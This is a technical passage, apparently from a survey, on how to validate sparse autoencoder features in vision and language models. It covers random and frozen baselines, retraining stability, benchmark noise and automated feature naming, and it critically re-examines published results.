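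A designer who sets a model's weights by hand can be certain of its mechanism. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, wired a unit to respond to feathers in photographs and doughnuts in synthetic images. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used tiny hand-built SAEs to check the software for an audit of sparse features. The audit divides the change an ablation causes in the intended output by the average change in the other outputs. This ratio should be infinite if every feature affects only its own output, and zero if a feature can never switch on.

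A hand-built network is useful for testing measuring tools, but it represents trained networks poorly because it lacks the entangled and redundant features that make them hard to explain. A compromise is to train a network small enough that researchers can read what it learned directly from its weights.

### Matched features that never switch on

Bal took this approach with a network that squeezes 32 numbers into 8 and tries to restore them:

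$$h=Wx,\qquad \hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

Each input is zero 95% of the time. Column $i$ of $W$ is the true direction of input $i$ among the eight activations. Training gave the earlier inputs more weight. The network dropped the ten least important inputs, which left 22 true features for an SAE to find.

Bal trained two TopK SAEs with 128 features each. The good one allowed 4 active features at a time, and a deliberately weakened one allowed 13. For each true feature, Bal found the sparse feature with the closest direction. Bal then set that sparse feature to zero on inputs where only the true feature was active.

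With the good SAE, the median ablation changed the right output about 169 times as much as the others, but with the weakened SAE the median was zero. Ablation had no effect in 17 of the weakened SAE's 22 matches, including one with a cosine similarity of 0.92. The good SAE had 2 such failures out of 22, both with a cosine similarity above 0.999.

In all 17 cases, the matched feature never switched on in 500 inputs that contained the true feature, so setting it to zero changed nothing. Cosine similarity compares the true direction with the direction $v_j$ that a sparse feature *adds* to the reconstruction. Whether the feature switches on depends on separate encoder weights, and in a TopK SAE it also depends on how strongly the other features respond. A feature can therefore have exactly the right direction and still never switch on, because other features always respond more strongly.

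The failures in the good SAE have a different cause. The small network saved space by giving some pairs of inputs opposite directions, $v$ and $-v$. The SAE had a feature with direction $v$. When only the input with direction $-v$ is present at strength 0.7, that feature gets a value of roughly $-0.7$ before the ReLU, which sets it to zero. Bal's matching ignored the sign of the cosine, so it counted the feature as an almost perfect match for both inputs.

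Keeping the sign would have ruled out those matches, so they are stronger evidence against unsigned matching than against the SAE. An SAE that reconstructs the activations well must represent the $-v$ side somehow, possibly with another feature. The direction still worked for steering. When Bal forced one of the silent features on with a negative sign, the right output changed 310 times as much as the others.

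The paper's abstract makes the result sound more general than it is. According to the abstract, up to 77% of the features that passed a standard bar of 0.90 cosine similarity had no causal effect. But the 77% is 17 of all 22 matches, and Bal names only one of those 17 as passing the bar. In a later run with stricter control over randomness, 18 of the weakened SAE's matches passed, and 3 of those never switched on. All 22 of the good SAE's matches passed, and 2 never switched on. All five failures involved opposite directions. The audit shows that a match by direction can fail completely, but not that most matches do.

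Before trusting a match, an analyst can easily measure the feature's recall, which is how often it is active when the concept is present. Recall also matters for Korznikov and colleagues' results on synthetic activations. They too counted a true feature as recovered if an SAE direction came close to it, so an SAE may detect fewer features than their figures suggest.

### From simple scenes to large models

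A failure on a simple benchmark is more informative than a success. If a method can't find five shapes in a small network, there's little reason to trust it with thousands of features in a large one. But a method that passes the simple test may still fail on the larger network.

Results can change from one network to another, even on identical images. In the FunnyBirds scores, RISE beats integrated gradients on VGG16 and ViT-B/16 but falls slightly behind it on ResNet-50. Realistic images may matter less than the choice of network, since results hardly changed when Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured parts.

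FLUENT offers a more direct comparison, because Mirhaji and colleagues also tested it on photographs of bees. Of the four networks they feature, the one with the best rule accuracy on synthetic images was the worst on bees:

| Network | Synthetic images | Bee photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (DINO) | 96.7% | 84.3% |
| Swin-B | 94.7% | 98.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 69.7% | 87.8% |

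The bee results are also flawed, because every bee in a group has the same concept labels, whether or not a feature is visible in the photograph, and the test images appear in the data used to estimate the classifier's error rates. The synthetic ranking still was not useful for predicting which network would do best on photographs.

Bal tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, a language model. The true concept directions in this model are unknown, so Bal estimated them from example prompts for 83 concepts and lowered the matching threshold to a cosine similarity of 0.5. Only seven concepts met it, and one of the matched features never activated. With only seven cases, the true share of matched features that never activate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%.

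Planted concepts also tend to be far more common than the ones an analyst may be looking for. Each of Yeh and colleagues' shapes appears in half of the images, and each object in the collages appears in 20% to 44% of them. So a dictionary could separate every object in a collage and still have no feature for something rare, such as a watermark.

Researchers can narrow this gap by planting a known shortcut in a large model. They could add a rare mark to the training photographs of one class, fine-tune an ordinary classifier on them, and confirm with separate images that the mark changes its predictions. They could then check whether the dictionary has a feature for the mark and whether that feature gets a high importance score. Varying how many photographs carry the mark would show how rare a shortcut can be before the method misses it.

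Analysts can also plant a cue that a model *doesn't* use, without retraining the model. Yang and Kim start with the pixels of a dog and adjust them slightly until adding the dog to a scene leaves the logits almost unchanged. In one example, the logits moved by a distance of 0.2, compared with a total length of 31.9. The dog may still have internal effects that cancel out, but an explanation that calls it a main reason for the prediction is wrong. This test works on any model whose gradients are available, so analysts can check for false alarms on the model they want to explain.

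## Compare with random baselines and repeat the training

Planting a cue that a model doesn't use tests for false alarms about that cue only, while a random baseline can check a whole score for them. The analyst replaces something learned in training with random numbers, repeats the test and measures how far the score falls. If it hardly falls, a high score is poor evidence that the explanation captures anything learned.

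The idea is older than SAEs. Adebayo and colleagues published such checks in 2018 for saliency maps, another name for heatmaps. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, credit them with the comparison between a trained model and one with random weights. Tests of SAEs now use four baselines:

| Baseline | What is random | What an equally good score would mean |
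|---|---|---|
| Random network | the weights of the model under study; the SAE trains as usual | the score doesn't depend on what the network learned |
| Untrained SAE | all the SAE's weights; the network is a trained one | the score doesn't depend on what the SAE learned |
| Random activations | the features' values, which have no link to the image | chance is enough to produce the score |
| Partly frozen SAE | either the features' directions or the rules that switch them on | the score doesn't depend on learning that part |

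An untrained SAE is a tougher baseline than random activations because it receives a trained network's activations. If the network has a strong direction for birds, some of the SAE's thousands of random directions will partly align with it by chance.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues, who also ran the synthetic-activation experiment, built three partly frozen SAEs and trained each on the same data as an ordinary SAE.

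- The Frozen Decoder has random directions $v_j$ that never change. Only the rules that switch the features on can learn.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each direction move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- The Frozen Encoder has random switching rules. It learns only the activation thresholds and the directions.

All the scores come from language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described a feature from the texts that activated it most, and a second copy used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate the feature. For probing, a small classifier had to detect a concept, such as a positive review, from the single most relevant feature. The editing task was to change features so that the model would, for example, place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about Paris.

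The best frozen baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The scores were 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. However, these figures take the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline achieved all three:

| BatchTopK SAE, Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
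| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The Soft-Frozen Decoder comes closest overall, but it is less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given true feature lying within reach of its directions is below 1 in $10^{315}$. That rules out an exact match, but a partial match is easy. If $r$ is a feature's random starting direction and $t$ is a true feature perpendicular to it, the constraint allows

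$$v=0.8\,r+0.6\,t,$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the true feature. Two random directions in this layer, which has 2,304 activations, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So the Soft-Frozen Decoder can learn a good deal about real features. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the largest possible similarity in this example to 0.31, probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. These two tests therefore seem fairly insensitive to how accurate the directions are.

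### What the significance tests add

The results in the paper's appendix are more favourable to trained SAEs. The appendix compares them with five frozen variants, for two SAE types and three model layers, using three training runs of each. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The other 19 of the 60 probing and editing comparisons, about a third, showed no significant difference, although the paper describes this share as roughly a quarter.

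Ten of those 19 comparisons involve the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which did significantly worse in only 2 of its 12 comparisons. The variants with completely frozen parts did significantly worse in 39 of 48. With three runs each, a test can also miss a real difference. In one comparison, the difference between probing scores of 0.81 and 0.76 was not significant.

The editing results are also hard to interpret in two of the three layers. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. In Gemma's layer 19 and in Llama 3 8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained ones. If a baseline matches a trained SAE in these layers, it may only be because neither can edit the model.

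The trained SAEs usually do better than the baselines, but often by so little that a good score is weak evidence that the features are right. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current metrics, not of SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE and comparing the gaps on each metric separately.

Their evidence on vision is much more limited. In an appendix, they compared published SAEs for four layers of CLIP with untrained SAEs of the same design. For rarely active features, they showed ImageNet images from different points in each feature's activation range. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 looked clearer than the untrained ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The comparison has no scores and uses untrained SAEs rather than the frozen baselines, so we don't know how those baselines would do on a vision model.

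### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap and colleagues randomised the network instead. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A larger language model wrote a description of each feature, then judged whether the words marked in a set of texts were the ones that activated it.

The results for trained and random networks overlapped on the largest model, but the random networks scored lower on the smallest. A control condition used the trained model but gave every word a new random vector each time the word appeared, and it scored close to chance.

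The control helps explain the result. A random network still receives the same vector whenever "Paris" appears, and similar inputs tend to produce similar activations. So an SAE can learn a feature that is correctly described as "fires on the word Paris". Heap and colleagues acknowledge that such an SAE might be faithfully describing the simple computation a random network performs. The network preserves structure already in the text, and may even strengthen it.

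If so, the descriptions may still be accurate despite the overlap, but their accuracy is not evidence that the SAE has found something the network learned. However, features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, whereas features from the random networks mostly responded to only one word or a few.

The experiment covers only language models, but the objection probably applies to vision models too. A random vision network is likely to preserve a lot of information about colour, so an SAE trained on it could have a feature for green patches that people would label "grass". An analyst could check which named concepts still appear when the network's weights are random. Finding "green" would be unsurprising, but if "beak" also appeared, the analyst would need to re-examine the evidence for "beak" in the trained network.

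### Which scores detect an untrained SAE on CLIP

Klotz and colleagues ran the most useful comparison for vision. They scored trained SAEs on CLIP, an untrained TopK SAE and random activations with several metrics, on both CUB and COCO. They show the scores only in a chart, but the pattern is clear:

| Metric | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score | agreement between features and human labels | clearly lower for both baselines |
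| TAPAScore | response to edits of one attribute | near zero for both baselines |
| Monosemanticity score | similarity of the images that activate a feature | hardly changes |
| FMS | how well features predict labelled attributes | hardly changes on CUB, but separates the conditions on COCO |
| CKNNA | whether images with similar activations also have similar feature values | falls for random activations, but is *higher* for the untrained SAE than for trained ones |

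TAPAScore separates the conditions best, probably because it accounts for the direction of a change. If a feature switches on in 20% of the edited pairs and off in another 20%, the changes cancel out. CKNNA probably fails because random projections tend to keep nearby points close together, so an untrained SAE can preserve which images are neighbours without meaningful features.

The comparison is a little unfair to the monosemanticity score and FMS, because Klotz and colleagues average them over all features. As they acknowledge, the scores weren't designed to judge a whole SAE. A score can still help find the best individual features even if its average is a poor measure of the whole SAE.

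Passing is also only a minimum requirement, because an inaccurate label could pass. The feature that matched "sports ball" but seemed to respond to tennis came from a trained SAE, and its match with the label would probably score higher than one from an untrained SAE. CLIP was trained in every condition, so the experiment doesn't show how much of any score depends on what CLIP learned.

### Subtract the untrained score

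Untrained SAEs also help when comparing dictionaries of different sizes. Suppose each random feature has a 0.1% chance of matching a label fairly well by luck. With $k$ features, the chance of at least one such match is $1-0.999^k$, which is 12% for 128 features and 98% for 4,096. The untrained SAE's matching score did rise steadily with dictionary size, on both datasets and for both CLIP and DINOv2.

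This is why Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, using the same procedure to choose features in both. The correction can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example:

| Dictionary | Trained | Untrained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 features | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4,096 features | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Comparing with a random baseline can also show that an SAE has learned nothing useful for the test. For JumpReLU SAEs with 128 or 256 features, trained on DINOv2's activations for COCO, the difference from the baseline was close to zero.

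An untrained score of 0.22 leaves less room for improvement than one of 0.10, so it is better to publish the trained and untrained scores as well as their difference. The untrained SAE should also have about as many active features per image as the trained one, because that number affects how many labels it matches by chance. Choosing features on one set of images and scoring them on another would remove some of these chance matches.

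### Train the dictionary again

An SAE starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. If two SAEs trained on the same activations with different seeds learn different features, it is unclear which set describes the model.

The features come out in an arbitrary order, so the first step is to pair them up. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues define stability as the average cosine similarity under the best possible pairing:

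$$\text{stability}=\max_{\pi}\;\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\big(v_j,\,v'_{\pi(j)}\big).$$

Here $v_j$ and $v'_j$ are the concept vectors from the two runs, and $\pi$ pairs each vector in one dictionary with exactly one in the other. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possible one.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also reports the share of features whose closest counterpart has a similarity above 0.7. This threshold is fairly low because a vector halfway between two perpendicular vectors has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so a feature that merges two concepts could count as a match for either. The paper's strictest measure requires a match in both the features' directions and the rules for when they switch on, which guards against the problem Bal found, where a feature with the right direction never switched on.

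Agreement between seeds varies widely. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features were shared between seeds in an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B. Agreement can also depend heavily on sparsity. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. It also reports that statistics from a single run predicted fairly well which features would be stable, which could save some retraining.

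On DINOv2, with dictionaries of 2,000 concepts, Fel and colleagues measured a stability of 0.54 for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, 0.71 for ReLU SAEs and about 0.93 for two versions of non-negative factorisation. They suggest, as a first approximation, that half of a TopK SAE's concepts survive a new seed and half are new. The average would also be 0.54 if every concept had shifted by the same moderate amount, but the full distribution of similarities would distinguish the two cases.

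Instability can affect the explanation a user sees. In one example from the paper, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no good counterpart in a second run, where the closest match had a similarity of 0.58.

### Archetypal SAEs and their shared starting point

Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs as a remedy. These SAEs build their concept vectors by averaging the centres of 32,000 k-means clusters of real activations. They raised stability on DINOv2 to 0.93.

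In June 2026, Brzozowski and Chung argued in *Ablating Archetypes* that this stability came from the starting point. Two ordinary SAEs start from unrelated random vectors, but in the reference code every archetypal run starts with its concept vectors on the same cluster centres. The runs therefore have identical dictionaries before training, so their agreement afterwards doesn't show that they converged.

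To test this, they gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting vectors. They report distance, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity, so lower means more stable. On DINOv2, the results were:

| SAE | Distance between runs | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 |

When runs started from the same initialization, the ordinary SAE was much more stable than the archetypal one. Training moved the archetypal runs from a distance of zero to 0.243 apart.

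Brzozowski and Chung also found that an offset shared by all the activations can inflate cosine similarity. For example, the vectors $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ have a similarity of 0, but adding the same offset to both gives $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, which have a similarity of 0.5. Subtracting the mean activation reduced the average similarity of DINOv2's cluster centres from 0.30 to about zero. Fel and colleagues say they standardised the activations, which would remove the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. It isn't clear whether the omission affected the figures in the original paper.

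The reply's DINOv2 experiment used only pictures of rabbits and one group of settings. The reply tested whether runs from different starting points converge only on Pythia-160m, a small language model. In that test, the distance between ordinary TopK SAEs fell to about 0.17, while the distance between archetypal SAEs fell from 0.88 to about 0.35. The reply therefore shows that a shared start is enough to produce high stability on DINOv2, but not whether archetypal SAEs would converge there from different starts.

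It also doesn't settle what explains their other advantages. For example, archetypal SAEs separated the objects in collages much better than standard ones did. An ordinary SAE with the same k-means start would be a good control for that result too.

### Does instability mean the features are unfaithful?

An unstable feature can still be faithful. Suppose one run has separate features for red and yellow plumage, while another has a feature for orange plumage and one for plumage that is more red than yellow. Both pairs can describe the same activations, and changing any of the four features could change the output. Instability does undermine the claim that either pair contains *the* features the model uses. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the model's real features.

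Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence for this kind of ambiguity. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2. For each feature in a chosen run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7. Most features had a counterpart in either nearly all of the other runs or almost none.

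The unstable features differed individually across runs, but together they covered much the same region of activation space, so the runs seem to have divided the same region differently. For such features, it makes more sense to ablate the whole group than to interpret each one separately.

Gerasimov and colleagues also removed stable and unstable features and measured how much this damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Unstable features fired less often, on 0.18% of words and word pieces against 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many. Removing the unstable features still did far less damage.

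This is reassuring for explanations of typical behaviour, but it's weaker evidence about shortcuts. A feature for a rare watermark would have little effect on average, even if it determined the prediction whenever the watermark appeared. Discarding unstable features could therefore remove the ones an auditor is looking for.

Stability doesn't prove faithfulness either. The vision model's individual neurons are the same in every run, even if they respond to many unrelated things. If stripes and grass always appear together in the training pictures, every run could produce the same merged feature. Repeating the training tests whether the result depends on the seed, but it can't detect an error that the data causes in every run.

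The most relevant check on a particular explanation is whether its conclusion holds when the dictionary is retrained. An analyst can retrain the dictionary several times, recompute the importance scores and see whether stripes still matter for "zebra", even if a different feature or group of features represents them each time.

### Test the benchmark as well

The scores themselves can also vary from run to run. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the quality metrics in SAEBench, the test suite for language-model SAEs. The first check was to score the same SAE five times with different random seeds. Any variation must then come from the metric. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs with one score each need to differ by about $3.93\,s$ before the difference is reliable:

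| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

By this standard, probing scores of 0.69 and 0.72, like those in Korznikov and colleagues' headline comparison, would be too close to distinguish if each came from a single run. They averaged three runs, which lowers the threshold, and used a different SAE, so the standard applies only approximately. The difference between their interpretability scores, 0.87 and 0.90, is small but more likely to be real.

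Chanin then scored SAEs repeatedly during training. A good metric's scores should generally improve as the SAE learns, but with 500 features removed, the scores from targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal got worse. The first metric removes the features most relevant to one class and checks whether a classifier for that class suffers more than classifiers for other classes. The second trains a deliberately biased classifier and measures how much of the bias disappears when certain features are removed. Both resemble deletion tests, but they measure the effect on small added classifiers instead of the model's own output. On synthetic activations with known features, spurious correlation removal even tended to give better SAEs lower scores when it removed many features.

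Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE with small design differences, using three seeds for each. Only 7 of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different version scored best for each seed, so if each version had been trained only once, the ranking would have depended mostly on the seeds.

Vision researchers can run the same checks by scoring one SAE several times, scoring copies saved during training, and training each version from several seeds. CKNNA may not pass the second check, because Klotz and colleagues' untrained SAE had a higher CKNNA score than their trained ones.

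## Test whether the features can be named and understood

A feature that reappears in every training run is still only a number attached to a direction, and it needs a name before it can appear in an explanation. When there are thousands of features, a program usually names them. Each name is a claim about what the feature responds to, and it can fit the few images it was based on but be wrong about the rest.

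### How programs choose names

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, pick a name from a list in three steps:

1. CLIP scores every picture in a collection against every word on the list, for example the 20,000 most common English words.
2. The network under study processes the same pictures, and the program records each unit's average activation on each picture.
3. The program picks the word whose scores best match the unit's activations, with a deduction for words that fit most pictures anyway.

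MILAN, the method in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), writes a phrase instead. It takes the 15 images that activate a unit most, marks the active regions $E$, and searches for the description $d$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d).$$

Here $p(d\mid E)$ is the probability that a person would describe those regions with $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use $d$ regardless of the unit. MILAN estimates both from about 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for 20,000 units.

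The second term penalises vague descriptions, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose "an object" has a probability of 0.2 both for this unit and in general, while "grass near animals" has a probability of 0.02 for this unit and 0.0001 in general. With $\lambda=1$ they score 0 and 5.3, so MILAN would choose the more specific phrase. But the full penalty produces clumsy phrases, so MILAN uses $\lambda=0.2$. The scores are then −1.3 and −2.1, and it chooses "an object". MILAN's known failures include vague descriptions and plain mistakes, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes.

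Newer methods use a large language model to describe features. In Describe-and-Dissect, the model summarises what the images that activate a feature most strongly have in common. In MAIA, it generates and edits images to test possible descriptions, and in *LINE* (2026), it revises its description over several rounds.

Oikarinen and Weng tested the names given by their method, CLIP-Dissect, on a classifier's output units, where the correct name is the class name. They scored each name by how close it was in meaning to the class name, with 1 for identical. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.53 when choosing from the 20,000 words, compared with 0.30 for Network Dissection and 0.28 for MILAN. It scored 0.97 when choosing from the class names. Output units are an easy case because training forces each of them to match a nameable class. Oikarinen and Weng also judged the names of 500 randomly chosen units and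 rated 65.5% of them a good match.

Errors made by the model that names the features also end up in the names. CLIP often predicts a bird's usual crown colour when the picture shows a different one, so a method that relies on CLIP could easily label a feature that detects blue jays "blue crown".

### Does the name predict where the feature fires?

A good name should let someone who has never seen the feature's activations say which new images will activate it. Let $a_i$ be the feature's value on image $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the named thing is in the image and 0 if not. A sound score is the correlation between the two across a whole collection, leaving out the images that suggested the name:

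$$\rho=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}.$$

Here $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_c$ are the standard deviations. Finding $c_i$ for every image takes a lot of work, so researchers often use one of two shortcuts, which have opposite biases.

**Generated images.** *CoSy* (2024) generates images of the named concept and compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary images. One of its scores, the AUC, is the probability that a generated image activates the unit more strongly than an ordinary image does. Suppose a unit has the value 5 for every dog or cat and 0 for everything else, and 2% of ordinary images show a dog or cat. Generated images of dogs and generated images of pets in general both get an AUC of 0.99, so the test can't show that "dog" is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues found this problem in evaluations with generated images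 generally, because nobody has labelled the ordinary images that also contain the concept.

**Top and random images.** Half the test images are among those that activate the feature most strongly, and the other half are random. Suppose a feature responds to pets, which appear in 2% of ordinary pictures, and another 5% show other animals. Over the full collection, the name "animal" is wrong for about 5 of every 7 images it covers. In a sample of 25 top images and 25 random ones, it covers about 27 images and is wrong for about one. When Oikarinen and colleagues added wrong labels to a correct concept, the correlation fell for more than 99% of units when measured over all images, but for only 60% when measured on top-and-random samples.

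In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) evaluated explanations over the whole image collection at a reasonable cost. They showed raters mostly images where the unit was active and a model that takes little compute expected the concept. They then gave each image less weight the more likely it was to be sampled, which removes the bias that top-and-random sampling leaves.

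Their raters were also sometimes careless and gave wrong answers 13% of the time, which is a serious problem when a concept is rare. If 50 of 50,000 images contain the concept, a single rater with that error rate would mark about 44 of them correctly and about 6,500 others by mistake. So they combined the ratings with a prior estimate of how likely each image was to contain the concept. Together, these measures cut the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720.

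The study covered 100 units in each of two classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer:

| Method | How it finds the name | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | picks the concept that best fits the unit's whole range of activations | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | picks a word with CLIP's help | 0.160 |
| MAIA | a language model experiments with images | 0.125 |
| INVERT | picks from the dataset's own class labels | 0.122 |
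| Describe-and-Dissect | a language model summarises the top images | 0.120 |

The language-model methods did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that these methods focus on the strongest activations and so give names that are too specific, and that they vary more in quality from unit to unit.

All five correlations are low, but the test used ordinary neurons, and no single name fits a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. In an automated version of the test on the ResNet-50, one form of Linear Explanations scored 0.18 with a single concept and 0.29 with weighted sums of about four concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". Names might fit sparse features better, and the researchers expect this especially for the language-model methods, though they didn't test it.

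The choice of test images can also make a name look worse than it is. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a score of 0.160 for the names of visual neurons, but each neuron was tested only on images from the 20 that activated it most. The simulator had to predict which of several strong activations was strongest, and even a correct name helps little with that. Names that a language model derived from random examples scored 0.140, so using the top images instead barely raised the score on this test.

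### The monosemanticity score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues proposed a score that needs no name, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. A separate image encoder, usually DINOv2, measures the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ between images $n$ and $m$. With $\tilde a_n$ for the feature's value on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}.$$

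This is the average similarity of all pairs of images, with most weight on pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly. Suppose a feature has the value 1 on two images of parrots and 0.1 on an image of a ruler. The similarity between the parrots is 0.9, and the similarity between the ruler and each parrot is 0.1. The score is $0.92/1.2=0.77$. If the feature also had the value 1 on the ruler, the score would fall to 0.37.

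To check the score against human judgement, they showed people the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set looked more similar and more focused on one thing. The study had 71 participants and 1,000 pairs of units, and the majority of three answers decided each pair. People agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement rose from 57% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

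The 82.8% figure gives equal weight to small and large score differences, but small ones are more common. In the final layer of CLIP, the SAEs in the study had average scores of about 0.2, with a standard deviation of almost 0.2. Two random features would typically differ by roughly 0.2, and people agreed with the score only about two-thirds of the time when the difference was that small. So the score is good at separating very uniform features from very mixed ones, but less useful for comparing two ordinary ones.

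The scale also depends on the encoder used to measure similarity, so scores from different encoders aren't comparable. CLIP's own neurons averaged 0.01 with DINOv2 and 0.48 with a smaller CLIP model.

People in this study did not name the features, so their agreement with the score shows only that it tracks visible similarity. A feature for "three similar objects" would have very mixed top images and a low score, even though it is easy to understand. A feature whose top images all show a lawn would score well even if the analyst had named it after the dogs on the lawn. The score also hardly drops for an untrained SAE.

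### Caption, infer, predict and correlate

In September 2026, Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a naming test from language models to vision SAEs. It works as follows:

1. Train an SAE on patch activations.
2. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and have the captioning model LLaVA 1.5 describe the textures, shapes and colours in each cell.
3. Take the ten images that activate a feature most. Give a language model the captions for five of them, along with the feature's strength in each cell on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask for the common concept.
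4. Give a language model that concept and the captions for the other five images and five random ones. Ask it to predict the feature's strength in all 160 cells.
5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

They averaged this score over 200 features for each of the 27 combinations of encoder, dataset and SAE type (three of each). One type, the matching pursuit SAE, picks features one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits what the earlier features left unexplained.

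| SAE type | Active features per patch, out of 12,288 | Explained variance | Mean naming score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 6,150 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | about 100 | 0.89–0.99 | 0.28–0.43 |

Good reconstruction didn't guarantee features that a language model could name. Explained variance was between 0.89 and 0.99 in every case, but mean naming scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

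But two of the three SAE types, ReLU and TopK, were hardly sparse. They described each patch with more active features than the 384 or 768 activations the encoders produce, so it isn't surprising that their features reconstruct well but are hard to interpret. The matching pursuit results were the best, and they are more relevant to SAEs with a few dozen active features. The 200 scored features had the highest average activation, so the scores don't cover the rare features that an auditor might care about most.

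As a control, the researchers shuffled the captions in one configuration. The mean score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions carry information about where the features fire. Swapping the names between features would also help, because a vague name may be enough to separate top images from random ones.

In the paper's worked example, one feature from an SAE trained on bird photographs had a strength of 5 on a patch of grass, 6 on a leaf, 6 on a patch of cloudy sky and 3 on feathers. The language model named it "green vegetation", and the name scored 0.76 even though the sky isn't vegetation. The feature may well respond to whatever is behind the bird.

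Low scores are also hard to interpret. Chiaburu and colleagues caution that captions lose visual detail and that errors build up along the chain, so a low score may be caused by the captioner. In one configuration, the score rose from 0.20 with a 2-billion-parameter language model to 0.33 with 4 billion, but larger models made little difference, scoring 0.35 at 12 billion and 0.33 at 26 billion. The features and the captioner, which dates from 2023, are therefore more likely to be limiting the score. Current models can take images as input directly, which would remove the need for captions.

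### When the metrics disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues compared seven metrics across the 27 configurations, including explained variance, sparsity, the monosemanticity score and the naming score. Only 3 of the 21 pairs of metrics had a correlation stronger than 0.6 in either direction, and two of those three had the opposite sign from what the researchers expected. The naming score and the monosemanticity score didn't correlate with each other, and neither correlated strongly with any other metric.

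Part of this disagreement may come from the monosemanticity formula printed in their paper, which divides by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight. Suppose a feature has the value 1 on 10 of 1,000 images and 0 on the others, and those ten images have a similarity of 0.9. Pach and colleagues' formula gives 0.9, while the printed one gives about 0.00008. The printed formula gives sparse features very low scores however similar their images are, and the matching pursuit SAEs, which were by far the sparsest, scored lowest. It could also explain why DINOv2's raw activations scored higher than the SAE features (0.060 against 0.050), whereas Pach and colleagues found the reverse by a wide margin.

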